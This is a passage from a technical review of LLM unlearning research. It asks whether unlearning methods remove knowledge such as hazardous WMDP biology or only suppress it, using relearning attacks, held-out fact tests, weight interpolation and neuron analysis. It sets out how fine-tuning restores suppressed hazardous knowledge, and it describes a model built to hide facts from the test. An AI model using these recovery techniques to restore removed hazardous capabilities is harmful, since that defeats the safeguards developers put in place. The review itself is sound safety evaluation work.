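Unrelated text can't teach the forgotten abstracts, so the rise to 65.7% must come from something the weights still contained. That could be a general ability to predict abstracts and code. Accuracy presumably counts correctly predicted tokens, and a capable model gets many of them right even in texts it has never seen. A comparison with a model never trained on these texts would settle how much of the recovery is memory. Few people could retrain Yi-6B without them, but testing the existing model on abstracts and code written after its release could serve as a substitute. If accuracy on those recovered just as far, the model would have regained a general skill rather than its memory of particular texts.

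Several methods that don't retrain the model failed to recover the forgotten information at this same setting. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, rewording the input and adding five examples from the forget set all left accuracy at 0.03% or below. Their failure therefore doesn't show that the information was removed.

Xu and colleagues also report a case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without catastrophic damage, using GradDiff with WAGLE, which updates only the weights it rates as most influential. After 50 requests, forget accuracy was 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But this description understates the damage, since retain accuracy had dropped by 14 points. The relearning test also left out the forget set, even though a tenth of that set had been enough to restore most of the accuracy after plain gradient ascent.

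Two of the paper's tables give different forget accuracies for gradient ascent with a KL term at the lowest learning rate. After 100 requests, the accuracy is 3.8% in one table and 35.4% in the other, so these figures need care. The figures for plain gradient ascent match.

### Neurons that work against the answer

Unlearning could lower an answer's probability by weakening the parts of the model that support it or by strengthening parts that oppose it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tried to tell these apart. They use "neuron" for a single number in a layer's activations, and define its influence on an answer as

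$$A=h\,\frac{\partial P(y|x)}{\partial h}$$

where $h$ is the neuron's value and $P(y|x)$ is the probability of the correct answer. A positive influence supports the answer and a negative one opposes it. Yang and colleagues compared the strongest influences before and after unlearning, using three-option questions about celebrities and a three-billion-weight Llama.

Most methods increased negative influence more than they reduced positive influence. The neurons responsible are called "spurious unlearning neurons" because they hide an answer that other neurons still support. With GradDiff, positive influence weakened only in the last layers. The new negative influence appeared mainly in the query and key parts of attention, which control how much information flows from one token to another.

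The logit lens gave independent evidence that the model retained information about the correct answers after GradDiff. A model that had lost a fact would choose the correct answer over a random wrong one half the time, but readings from layers 18 to 27 were right only about 20% of the time. To avoid the correct answer that consistently, the model must still distinguish it from the wrong one.

The influence measure depends on how probable the model's answer is, because a token's probability changes with its own logit at the rate $P(1-P)$. This rate is 0.0099 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.22 at one third. If unlearning lowers the answer's probability from 0.99 to one third, positive and negative influences can both become about 22 times larger, even if no neuron has changed its role. This may explain why positive influence also rose after GradDiff, which surprised Yang and colleagues. Using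 the gradient of the logit, or comparing models at the same answer probability, would reduce this distortion.

Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to GradDiff for changing negative influence. With this penalty, logit-lens accuracy stayed near 50%, and positive influence fell across many layers. To test recovery, they retrained each model on a tenth of the forget set and measured its accuracy on other forgotten facts. Accuracy reached 48% for GradDiff, 53% for RMU, 18% for NPO and 15% for SSIUU.

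All these models started the test at 0% because Yang and colleagues kept only the questions each model had answered wrongly. With three options, random guessing would raise the score to 33%. GradDiff and RMU clearly exceed that level, but NPO and SSIUU don't. Fine-tuning the Llama models on ordinary instructions gave between 13% and 33%, so those results aren't evidence of recovery either. The penalty seems to make the model more stable under further training, but it's less certain whether it also removes more knowledge.

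### Choosing layers on purpose

If ordinary unlearning hides knowledge behind a few altered layers, training other layers separately might reach that knowledge. Guo, Wen and colleagues (*Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, 2025) call the altered layers "cover layers" and try to get around them by re-inserting blocks of layers into the original model.

The method first runs GradDiff on the whole model. It then rates each layer's "knowledge density" by summing the absolute values of its gradients on the forget set, and groups neighbouring layers into blocks. Each high-density block is moved from the unlearned model into a frozen copy of the original, where GradDiff trains only that block, and is then returned to the unlearned model. The rest of the copy still supports the forget-set answers, so the training can't depend on other layers to suppress them.

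Guo and colleagues tested recovery with Deeb and Roger's method of retraining on some facts and testing on others. These are the accuracies for an eight-billion-weight Llama:

| Forget material | Original | GradDiff, unlearned | GradDiff, retrained | Re-insertion, unlearned | Re-insertion, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented birthdays | 99.3% | 64.9% | 80.2% | 36.9% | 43.9% |
| WMDP | 65.6% | 30.5% | 62.4% | 29.2% | 38.8% |
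| Years of historical events | 63.2% | 25.9% | 68.3% | 25.9% | 36.0% |
| MMLU | 54.7% | 35.0% | 57.6% | 16.5% | 28.0% |

After re-insertion, much less could be recovered from this model. Re-insertion also helped with WMDP and the historical years on Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights, but for the invented birthdays it ended at 47.1%, slightly above GradDiff's 46.5%. The MMLU result of 16.5% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the model was avoiding correct answers.

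These gains don't show that the chosen blocks contained the knowledge. Facts the model predicts with near certainty produce almost no gradient, so the ratings depend mostly on the facts it predicts least confidently. Density also rose sharply in the last two layers, which Guo and colleagues excluded because they attributed the rise to those layers' role in producing output. They may be right, but then high density doesn't reliably indicate stored knowledge, and it could be misleading in other layers too.

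Re-insertion could also work without removing anything. A block that has to stop the answer on its own, while every other layer still supports the answer, may learn to suppress it. Training several blocks this way would give the model several independent suppressors, and a short retraining run might not disable them all. The additional training may also help, and training randomly chosen blocks for the same number of steps would show how much the choice of blocks matters.

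Kim and colleagues' method, TULIP, uses the logit lens to find, for each answer token, the earliest layer from which the correct token stays the top prediction. It trains the activation at that layer to be orthogonal to the token's row in the output matrix, while a retain term holds activations on retained text steady at every layer.

On TOFU's 10% split, TULIP achieved a forget quality of 0.72 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, while the best of five other methods reached 0.16. On the 3-billion-parameter model, TULIP scored only 0.16, below the 0.37 of LUNAR, which pushes activations towards those that produce refusals. Kim and colleagues also report that TULIP withstands paraphrased questions and quantization, but neither test involves further training.

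TULIP selects the layer where the answer becomes readable, which can be well after the layers that stored or retrieved it. Training can also alter every layer up to that point, so the method doesn't confine the weight changes to one place. The logit lens is a poor way to check the result because TULIP's objective directly removes what the lens detects. Activation patching would be a better check, because later layers might still read the answer from another direction in the activations.

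Exchanging weights between the original and unlearned models would give stronger evidence that the knowledge is localized. Restoring the original weights in the selected layers should bring the answers back, while restoring an equal number of other layers should not. Putting only the selected unlearned layers into the original model should also make it forget. Layers that pass both tests are enough to cause the forgetting, but they could still be suppressing the knowledge rather than removing it. Deeb and Roger's retraining test would then show which had happened.

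## Checking the models that lie between the original and the unlearned weights

Swapping layers between the original and the unlearned model tests one part of the weight change at a time. Linear interpolation instead applies a fraction of the change in every layer at once:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u = \theta_0 + t\,\Delta W$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta_u$ are the original and unlearned weights, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The check needs no training. One builds the mixed model at about a dozen values of $t$, runs the same forget and retain samples through each, and plots both losses against $t$.

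The mixing should use 32-bit weights. If unlearning moved a weight by a single bf16 step, bf16 has no value between the old and new weights, so the mixed weight rounds to the old value when $t$ is below one half and to the new value when it is above. If most of the changed weights moved by one step, the model's behaviour would jump at $t=0.5$ purely because of rounding.

### Two losses, two kinds of barrier

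Two models are mode-connected if some path through the weights joins them without passing through much worse models. A barrier is a stretch of the path where the models do get worse. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, adapt the idea to unlearning, where one loss should stay low and the other high. For a path $\phi(t)$ between unlearned models $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, they require

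$$L_{\text{retain}}(\phi(t)) \le (1-t)\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_1) + t\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_2)$$

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\phi(t)) \ge (1-t)\,L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_1) + t\,L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_2)$$

A barrier is a rise in loss on the retain set or a drop in loss on the forget set. The drop means that a model between the original and the unlearned weights has regained some of the forget material.

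The second condition, taken literally, is almost impossible to meet when the models are close together. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so if the logits change in proportion to $t$, the loss on any text lies on or below the straight line between its two end values. The retain condition then always holds, and the forget condition holds only if the forget loss lies exactly on that line.

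In their measurements, Cheng and Amiri use a looser standard than the written condition, counting a barrier only where a score is worse than at both endpoints. For example, if the forget loss is 4 at one end, 8 at the other and 5 in the middle, the path fails the written condition, which requires at least 6 in the middle, but has no barrier by the looser standard.

### What the mode connectivity study found

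Cheng and Amiri tested gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, along with several methods for classifiers. They evaluated 16 evenly spaced points on each path. Some paths were straight lines and others were quadratic curves,

$$\phi(t) = t^2\,\theta_2 + (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_m$$

with a middle point $\theta_m$ that they trained to keep the losses good along the whole curve.

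Smooth paths usually joined models that differed only in their random seed. With NPO and SimNPO on MUSE, the models along these paths had forgotten well and kept their other knowledge. With the other three methods, a smooth path could also join two models that had unlearned poorly.

The training recipe affected the barrier between two models more than the seed did. The largest barrier averaged 3.0 between models trained with different seeds. It was 8.8 when only one of the two models had trained on its examples in a planned order, and 8.1 when only one had used an optimiser that takes curvature into account.

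Paths also became smoother as the model or the forget set grew. These are the largest barriers on the forget scores:

| Share of data to forget | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

The smoother paths came with worse unlearning, possibly because of how Cheng and Amiri measure barriers. If an endpoint still produces most of the forget material, the models between the endpoints can hardly score worse than that endpoint.

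This complicates their proposal to use smoothness as a sign that a forget set is easy to unlearn. The largest barrier was 18.5 on a split known to be hard and 10.3 on an easy one, which supports the proposal. But on the largest model, a barrier of 0.0 coincided with poor unlearning, so a small barrier is weak evidence of an easy forget set until one has checked how well the endpoints forgot.

Models on a smooth path can still differ in ways the main scores don't measure. With RMU on MUSE's news task, the scores for reciting the articles to be forgotten, answering questions about them, and answering questions about retained articles barely changed along the path. But the privacy leakage score, which comes from a membership test, swung between roughly −100 and +100. The retrained reference model scores 0.

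Membership tests typically rank texts by how well the model predicts them, so a slight shift in the losses could reverse the order of forget texts and unseen texts without visibly changing the average losses. Anyone releasing an unlearned model should run the membership test on the exact checkpoint being released, because a neighbouring checkpoint with the same average losses may give a different result.

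### Similarity to retraining

Cheng and Amiri also drew straight lines from unlearned models to retrained ones. They rely on a finding by Lubana and colleagues that models joined by a straight low-loss line tend to use the same features to make predictions. Utility stayed fairly stable along the line for most methods other than gradient ascent. Only NPO also had smooth forgetting scores, so Cheng and Amiri conclude that the other methods reach their results through different mechanisms from retraining.

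Forget quality, one of the forgetting scores on TOFU, is the p-value of a test and equals 1 at the retrained end of the line. An unlearned model that fails the test scores close to 0, so the curve has to climb steeply somewhere, whatever the two models' mechanisms are. NPO may look different mainly because it does better on this test. In Yin and colleagues' comparison of fourteen methods, NPO still fell short of the reference's answer margin.

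The comparison between methods has a similar problem. Gradient ascent was smoothly connected to every other method on MUSE's forget scores, and Cheng and Amiri took this to mean that the methods handle forget examples in the same way. A simpler explanation is that gradient ascent often wrecks the model, and mixing a wrecked model with one that no longer reproduces the text is unlikely to bring the text back.

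### Does suppression come before forgetting?

Cheng and Amiri tested models along the line from the original weights to the unlearned ones and found that behaviour hardly changed until $t$, the position on that line, passed some threshold. On MUSE, word-for-word reproduction fell before question answering did. On TOFU, word overlap with the correct answers improved before forget quality did. They conclude that models first suppress the text and only later forget what it says.

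A threshold can appear even if nothing special happens at that point in the weights. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the answer margin falls evenly from 4.6 to −4.6. At five evenly spaced points, the correct token's probability is 0.99, 0.91, 0.50, 0.09 and 0.01. A score based on the model's top choice changes even more abruptly, because that choice flips exactly halfway.

The order in which the MUSE scores fall could come from the length of the outputs. If a model gets each token right 95% of the time, it completes a 20-token passage without error 36% of the time and a two-token answer 90% of the time. The recitation score therefore tends to fall first, even when the model is losing both kinds of text at the same rate per token.

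The delay on TOFU has a further cause. Forget quality comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap $D$ between the distributions of a score in the two models. For two samples of $n$ questions, the p-value is roughly $2e^{-nD^2}$ unless $D$ is very small. TOFU's 5% split has 200 questions, which gives:

| Gap $D$ | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.00000003 |
| 0.25 | 0.000007 |
| 0.20 | 0.0007 |
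| 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 |

As the gap closes steadily, the p-value stays near zero and then rises sharply. *GRU* (2025), a paper on the trade-off between forgetting and retention, gives the original model's forget quality as −28.8 on the 5% split and −40.5 on the 10% split. These values make sense only as logarithms, and a logarithmic scale would show much of the progress that a linear scale hides.

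The threshold largely disappears with a more gradual score. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) interpolated along the same kind of line on TOFU's 5% split, using two models and four methods, including gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO. Extraction strength, which measures how readily a model completes an answer from its opening words, changed smoothly and mostly in one direction as $t$ rose. TOFU is a different benchmark from MUSE, but the result is evidence against a general threshold in the weights.

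Wang and colleagues use this smoothness to compare methods fairly. They move each unlearned model back towards the original until it has regained most of its extraction strength on retained data, then compare forgetting. On Llama-2-7B, extraction strength on the forget set was 0.77 before unlearning. After this adjustment it was 0.11 for NPO, 0.34 for GradDiff and 0.70 for gradient ascent, so nearly all of gradient ascent's apparent forgetting had depended on damage to the rest of the model. But on the smaller Phi-1.5, gradient ascent did better than both other methods.

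The words "first" and "later" also describe time, which $t$ does not measure. Training usually follows a curved path, and the model at $t=0.3$ may never have existed during the run. Saved checkpoints would show the real order. For each checkpoint $\theta_k$, its position along the line is

$$t_k = \frac{\langle \theta_k - \theta_0,\, \Delta W\rangle}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2}$$

and its distance from the line is $\lVert \theta_k - \theta(t_k)\rVert$. If the distances are small compared with $\lVert\Delta W\rVert$, interpolation is a fair substitute for the run.

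The next step is to measure the answer margin per token at each checkpoint, both on passages to recite and on answers to questions, and to record $D$ instead of its p-value. If the margins on questions still fall later than those on passages, the order doesn't come from the scoring. The later fall could still be further suppression. Relearning tests on an early and a late checkpoint, compared with the retrained reference, would show whether the late one had lost anything more.

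### Unlearning from a small part of the forget set

Researchers can also use interpolation to compare models trained on different amounts of forget data. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a coreset, a small subset that works as well as the full set. A random 5% of the forget set was usually enough for both RMU and NPO on WMDP and MUSE. With RMU, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.7% to 30.5% after training on the whole forget set and to 28.0% after training on 5% of it. MMLU accuracy was about 57% in both cases.

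The small subsets needed more epochs. With 1% of the data, RMU took over 70 epochs to match what it normally does in one. Seventy epochs on 1% of the data process about 70% as many examples as one epoch on all of it, so the run needed a similar amount of training but far fewer distinct examples.

WMDP accuracy stayed almost constant along the straight line between a model unlearned on a subset and one unlearned on the full set, especially for the 5% and 10% subsets. Pal and colleagues take this as strong evidence that both models lie in the same region of the loss. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because both runs start from the same weights and end near chance accuracy, which leaves little room for a mixture of the two to score differently.

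A second experiment supports a shared mechanism more directly. Pal and colleagues used a language model to pick out the subset's topic keywords, then trained on those words alone for 300 epochs. This produced most of the effect, and the resulting model completed forget text with nonsense.

These results suggest that the model mostly learns to respond badly to text with a certain vocabulary. If the objective removed facts one at a time, a model trained on 5% of the documents should still know what is in the other 95%. This behavior may suit a developer who wants to block all of hazardous biology, but it is a poor fit for a request to delete particular records and leave similar ones alone. Pal and colleagues expect the effect to shrink when the forget examples are independent of each other. TOFU's invented authors are closer to independent, but the researchers left TOFU out because its p-value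 is hard to interpret above 0.1.

The connected models also differed in how well their forgetting lasted. After fine-tuning on unrelated maths problems or news, the models that had unlearned from small subsets sometimes recovered the forgotten knowledge faster and more fully than those that had unlearned from the full set.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning

The sharpness of a loss is how much it can change within a short distance of the current weights. An unlearned model with a high forget loss may have neighbours where that loss is low, and a little further training could reach them. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, try to prevent this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Their objective is

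$$\min_\theta \;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\; L_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda L_r(\theta)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the weights, no longer than $\rho$, that does most to undo the forgetting. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the forget objective and move the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises it.
2. Compute the gradient again at that point.
3. Return to the starting weights and use the second gradient for the forget update, together with the usual retain gradient.

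For small $\rho$, this is close to minimising $L_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla L_f(\theta)\rVert$, so it penalises a steep forget objective.

The table shows the unlearned models' accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after brief training on a few forget examples. The original model scores about 64%.

| Further training | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, 1 epoch | 43% | 30% |
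| 40 examples, 1 epoch | 61% | 50% |
| 60 examples, 1 epoch | 63% | 55% |
| 20 examples, 3 epochs | 63% | 41% |

SAM clearly slowed the recovery but didn't stop it. Other ways of smoothing the objective, such as adding random noise or averaging checkpoints, generally helped less. On MUSE, further training changed the recitation score more than the question score. This fits the view that recitation is the more sensitive score during both unlearning and recovery.

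The protected neighbourhood is also very small. Fan and colleagues set its radius $\rho$ to 0.01, because 0.001 barely helped and 0.1 interfered with unlearning. In a model with seven billion weights, a single Adam step at a learning rate of 0.00001 can move the weights a distance of about 0.8, roughly 80 times $\rho$. Any protection against fine-tuning must therefore come from flatness far beyond the region the objective covers.

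Under NPO, a small gradient is ambiguous too. NPO's gradient shrinks as the forget answers become less likely, so training can reduce the penalty by making them even less likely, without flattening the forget loss. Fan and colleagues' plots show a flatter forget loss around the weights after SAM, but only along two random directions. In a space of billions of dimensions, those directions are almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the direction fine-tuning would take.

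Later results are less favourable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* tried SAM with three forget objectives on Llama-3.1-8B. SAM sometimes reduced recovery slightly, but the gains were inconsistent and often came with a loss of utility. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) added SAM to RMU and to CRISP, a method that suppresses selected features in the model's activations, and found no improvement. They explain that SAM suits methods that update all the weights, while RMU and CRISP update only some, so fine-tuning can recover the material through weights that SAM never covered.

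Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, compared methods on WMDP after tuning each to bring accuracy down to about 26%. Fan and colleagues' method left MMLU accuracy at 41.4%, compared with 58.1% for the original model and about 54% for the other three methods. SAUL itself applies SAM to both losses and sets a target $\alpha$ for the forget loss. A multiplier controls the strength of the forget push:

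$$\lambda^+ = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \mu(\alpha - L_{\text{forget}})\bigr)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the multiplier's previous value and $\mu$ sets how fast it changes. The multiplier grows while the forget loss is below the target and shrinks once the loss is above it. When the multiplier reaches zero, training uses only the retain loss. On TOFU's 1% split, this control mattered more than SAM. A combined score for retained knowledge was 61.2 with neither, 57.3 with SAM alone, 66.0 with the control alone and 72.8 with both.

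Choi and colleagues note that stability under small weight changes doesn't by itself imply resistance to recovery, and they offer no guarantee against relearning. The method also has to aim for the right amount of forgetting. They say a model should forget no more than necessary, but on MUSE's Harry Potter task the unlearned model scored 0.8 on questions about the books, while the retrained reference scored 28.9.

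## Testing for removal by further training

A relearning test gives a clear result when the extra training brings back forget-set material that it could not have taught. The weights must still have held that material, so unlearning had only suppressed it.

If further training doesn't bring the material back, the result is harder to interpret. The material may be gone, but the training may also have been too short, or the model may be too damaged to answer anything.

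### Comparing with the retrained reference

The important number is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and the retrained reference after both receive the same further training. For example, an unlearned model's accuracy on forget questions might rise from 30% to 60%. If the reference rises from 30% to 58%, the training accounts for nearly all of the unlearned model's gain. If the reference reaches only 32%, the other 28 points came from the unlearned model's weights.

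Choi and colleagues ran this comparison after unlearning 10% of a dataset, then trained each model on a random tenth of the forget set. The reference's extraction strength stayed low, so this training added little information about the remaining nine-tenths. NPO with the SOAP optimizer stayed close to the reference, while extraction strength rose sharply again for RMU with AdamW. The NPO result is about the closest to removal that published curves show. But extraction strength only counts exact completions, so the model might still be able to state some of the facts in other words.

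*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", recommends that every claim of unlearning name its reference model and explain where that model came from. If retraining is impossible, the reference should be the best available proxy for a retrained model. The paper also recommends comparing the unlearned model's utility with the reference's. Unlearning shouldn't suppress an ability the reference has, and an ability found only in the unlearned model suggests that the forget data still influences it.

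### Held-out items and matched starting points

Training on the forget set can teach the model its content again. Testers therefore train on one part of the forget set and measure recovery on another, or train only on retain data. Łucki and colleagues found that an RMU model's accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after training on just five retain examples, compared with 64.4% for the original model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the ideal outcome as one where the reference model recovers none of the forgotten content after such harmless training.

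Accuracy on held-out questions can rise even when the model had no knowledge to recover. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 predates TOFU, so it had never seen the invented authors. Its accuracy on the other questions still rose significantly, although Feng and colleagues had expected no transfer. They attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the benchmark. Another possible cause is overlap in authors, since the set has ten questions per author and some held-out questions would share an author with the training questions unless the split kept authors apart. In either case, a tester without a reference model would have mistaken the rise for recovered knowledge.

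Question format also affects the results of these tests. Feng and colleagues found that relearning usually needed fewer examples when those examples had the same format as the unlearning data. On hazardous biology, accuracy after further training returned to about its original level when they scored the letter the model preferred, but recovered much less when they scored the text of the answers, especially for NPO. They recommend testing several formats and limiting how much new information a test can put into the model.

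Models that start from different accuracies are hard to compare by how much accuracy they regain. A model that has forgotten almost nothing has little to regain, so a small gain could mean deep forgetting or almost none. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* deals with this by saving a checkpoint every epoch, running Deeb and Roger's test on each, and comparing methods at checkpoints with nearly equal forget accuracy and similar loss on Wikipedia text.

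### The utility check

A ruined model also fails to recover. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same amount of relearning and measured how much accuracy they regained on WMDP's biology and security questions:

| State after unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
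| Changed but not collapsed | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Damaged throughout | Gradient ascent, GradDiff, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The first group had forgotten almost nothing and the last had lost much of its general ability, yet both look like successful removal if judged by recovery alone. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on Wikipedia text had risen at least a hundredfold for all three damaged models.

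Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much unlearning changed the squared gradients of the loss on forget text. The size of this change had a rank correlation of 0.65 with recovery. This is weak evidence that the change predicts recovery, because the three unchanged models contribute to the correlation by having nothing to regain.

### Facts that can't be inferred from one another

Deeb and Roger (2024) control for leakage by using facts that are independent of each other. They retrained the unlearned model on four parts of 157 facts each and tested it on a fifth part of the same size. Unlearning had targeted all five parts, so retraining on four should undo any general suppression of answers without teaching the model the facts in the fifth.

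They built four datasets:

- major events of the twentieth century and their years;
- MMLU questions grouped so that the parts share no subject area;
- WMDP questions without those that test skills or repeat a fact;
- random birth years for invented names, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

Unlearning used plain text, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed merely by suppressing one format. The score is the recovery rate:

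$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

Both models receive the same retraining, so the recovery rate controls for general improvement at multiple-choice questions. But its denominator is the original model's accuracy, not that of a model that never knew the facts, so a rate above zero isn't by itself evidence of retained knowledge. If the original model scored 80%, a model guessing among four options would score about 25%, for a recovery rate of 31%.

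The recovery rate for pretrained facts was at least 88% with GradDiff, RMU and training on random wrong answers, as long as retain accuracy had fallen by no more than 5%. Retraining also brought back most of the forgotten years after stronger unlearning, in which Deeb and Roger weakened RMU's retain term until retain accuracy dropped to 25%. The need to protect other knowledge was therefore not the reason the facts stayed in the weights.

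#### The invented birthdays

The results differed for the birthdays, where the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scores close to 100%, a recovery rate of 35% means an accuracy of about 35%, only slightly above that control. GradDiff and training on wrong answers may therefore have removed most of what the model had learned from this dataset.

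The control scored 31.2%, above the 25% expected from guessing, but this could happen without leakage. Deeb and Roger report the best result over several training settings and epochs, and the margin of error with about 314 test answers is up to 5.5 points.

Two other results make the birthday finding less certain. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger's summary from when the paper first came out, reports that no technique came close to halving held-out accuracy on any of the four datasets. Guo and colleagues' later GradDiff run on invented birthdays ended at 80.2% accuracy after retraining, though their model had forgotten much less beforehand. Whether GradDiff removes fine-tuned facts seems to depend on the details of the run.

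#### Trying to fool the test

Retraining might fail to expose knowledge if the model hides each fact separately. To check this, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. The facts remained in the model because the layers that had learned them never changed. The retain set consisted of other birthdays, which pushed the model to hide particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Forget accuracy fell to 35% while retain accuracy stayed at 82%. Retraining quickly brought forget accuracy back to 83%.

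The test was also applied to RepNoise, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. With a broader search over training settings, the defended model recovered as well as the original did. Failure to recover under one training setting is therefore weak evidence of removal.

The test could miss knowledge that remains in the network if a method hid each fact in a different place, because retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden. The test also doesn't cover skills such as programming, because it is hard to divide a skill into pieces that reveal nothing about each other.

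#### Could a hole refill itself?

In the discussion under Roger's summary, one commenter suggested that the test could be too strict. Even if a method removed all knowledge of Harry Potter from a model, the gap might still have the shape of what was removed, and a little training on the subject could restore it all. Roger replied that someone misusing the model, or the model itself, might also be able to work out the missing knowledge from the gap. For example, if a method replaced every fact with its opposite, anyone who noticed could reverse the answers.

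The objection is somewhat convincing for connected knowledge, such as the plot of a novel, where one part helps a reader guess another. It is much less convincing for independent facts. If a model can recover one person's random birth year after further training only on other people's birth years, the hole left by unlearning still contains information about that year.

### Six models trained on maths

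Training on an unrelated subject is even less likely to reteach what a model has unlearned. The project write-up *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* took six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned hazardous biology and fine-tuned them on school maths problems. IDK-AP trains a model to say that it doesn't know, and ILU is an addition meant to make forgetting survive later fine-tuning. The original model scored 73.2% on questions about hazardous biology.

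| Method | Biology, before | Biology, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

The model unlearned with RMU regained more than nine-tenths of its lost accuracy after further training on text that contains no virology, while its MMLU score fell slightly. This clearly indicates that RMU had suppressed the model's knowledge of virology rather than removed it.

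Maths problems teach neither biology nor most of MMLU, so the rises in GradDiff's biology and MMLU scores must have drawn on knowledge that the weights still held, although the write-up treats the result as confounded because MMLU rose from chance level along with the biology score. It is unclear how much of the 54.1% a model could reach from ordinary biology without having read the hazardous documents. Finding out would require a reference model retrained without those documents, which WMDP lacks.

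A separate experiment in the write-up removed selected directions from the models' activations without any training. Plain NPO regained 64% of its lost accuracy, while GradDiff and NPO with ILU showed no confirmed recovery in 16 configurations each. Fine-tuning on maths then raised biology accuracy for both GradDiff and NPO with ILU, so their earlier lack of recovery was not evidence of removal. The rise for NPO with ILU is doubtful, however, because that model wrote incoherent text and fine-tuning may only have changed which answer letter it tended to pick.

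The models' generated text also raised doubts about the multiple-choice scores. Among answers that became correct in the activation experiment, only 40% for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU came with reasoning that supported them. The shares were just 63% and 60% even for answers that had been correct all along, so some of the bad reasoning came from damage that unlearning had already done. A recovered score can overstate what a model can explain, and it can also understate what the model's weights contain.

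### Distance from the original weights

Relearning tests take time and must be run with many settings, so researchers look for measurements that predict the results. Yin and colleagues' answer margin, the learning rate in Xu and colleagues' runs, and the return of answers after compression all give some indication of how a model will do on these tests. The simplest candidate is how far the weights moved.

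*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) found that distance predicted resistance well, but the study used small image classifiers, not language models. The team chose classifiers because they were feasible to retrain from scratch without the forget set, and because few would dispute that accuracy on images measures what a model knows.

In the main experiment, an 18-layer network learned to classify 50,000 small photographs and then had to forget 500 of them. Siddiqui and colleagues chose unusual aeroplanes for the 500, on which the retrained reference's accuracy was about 50%. Typical aeroplanes would have made the test uninformative, because a classifier recognises nearly all of them whether or not those pictures were in its training data.

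Several methods matched that 50% after unlearning. Further training on retain images alone then raised their forget accuracy to nearly 100%, while the reference's accuracy did not change, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept information about the forgotten images. The effect was somewhat weaker when the further training used new photographs instead of the retain set, which suggests that retraining on the original data helps restore what the network learned alongside it.

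Methods that left the weights close to the original were the most vulnerable. The models they produced also tended to have no barrier on the straight line back to the original weights, whereas a large barrier separated the retrained reference from the original model.

Siddiqui and colleagues then tried to make models resist relearning by increasing either their distance from the original weights or the loss barrier on the line between the original and unlearned weights. One method added random noise to all the weights and then trained on the retain set, and another rewarded distance from the original weights. Both produced models that resisted relearning much better than those from earlier methods. A third method trained the network to have a high loss halfway along the line. It created the largest barrier but moved the weights relatively little, and the resulting model was less resistant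 than the other two, so distance predicted resistance more reliably than the barrier did.

The most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new images. Unlearning took 100 epochs, a third as long as the original training, so adding noise and then training on the retain set comes close to partly retraining the network from scratch. This extra training may have caused the resistance by overwriting the old information, with distance only a side effect. Few developers could do the same with a language model, because they would have to repeat a large part of pretraining.

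### Which weights moved

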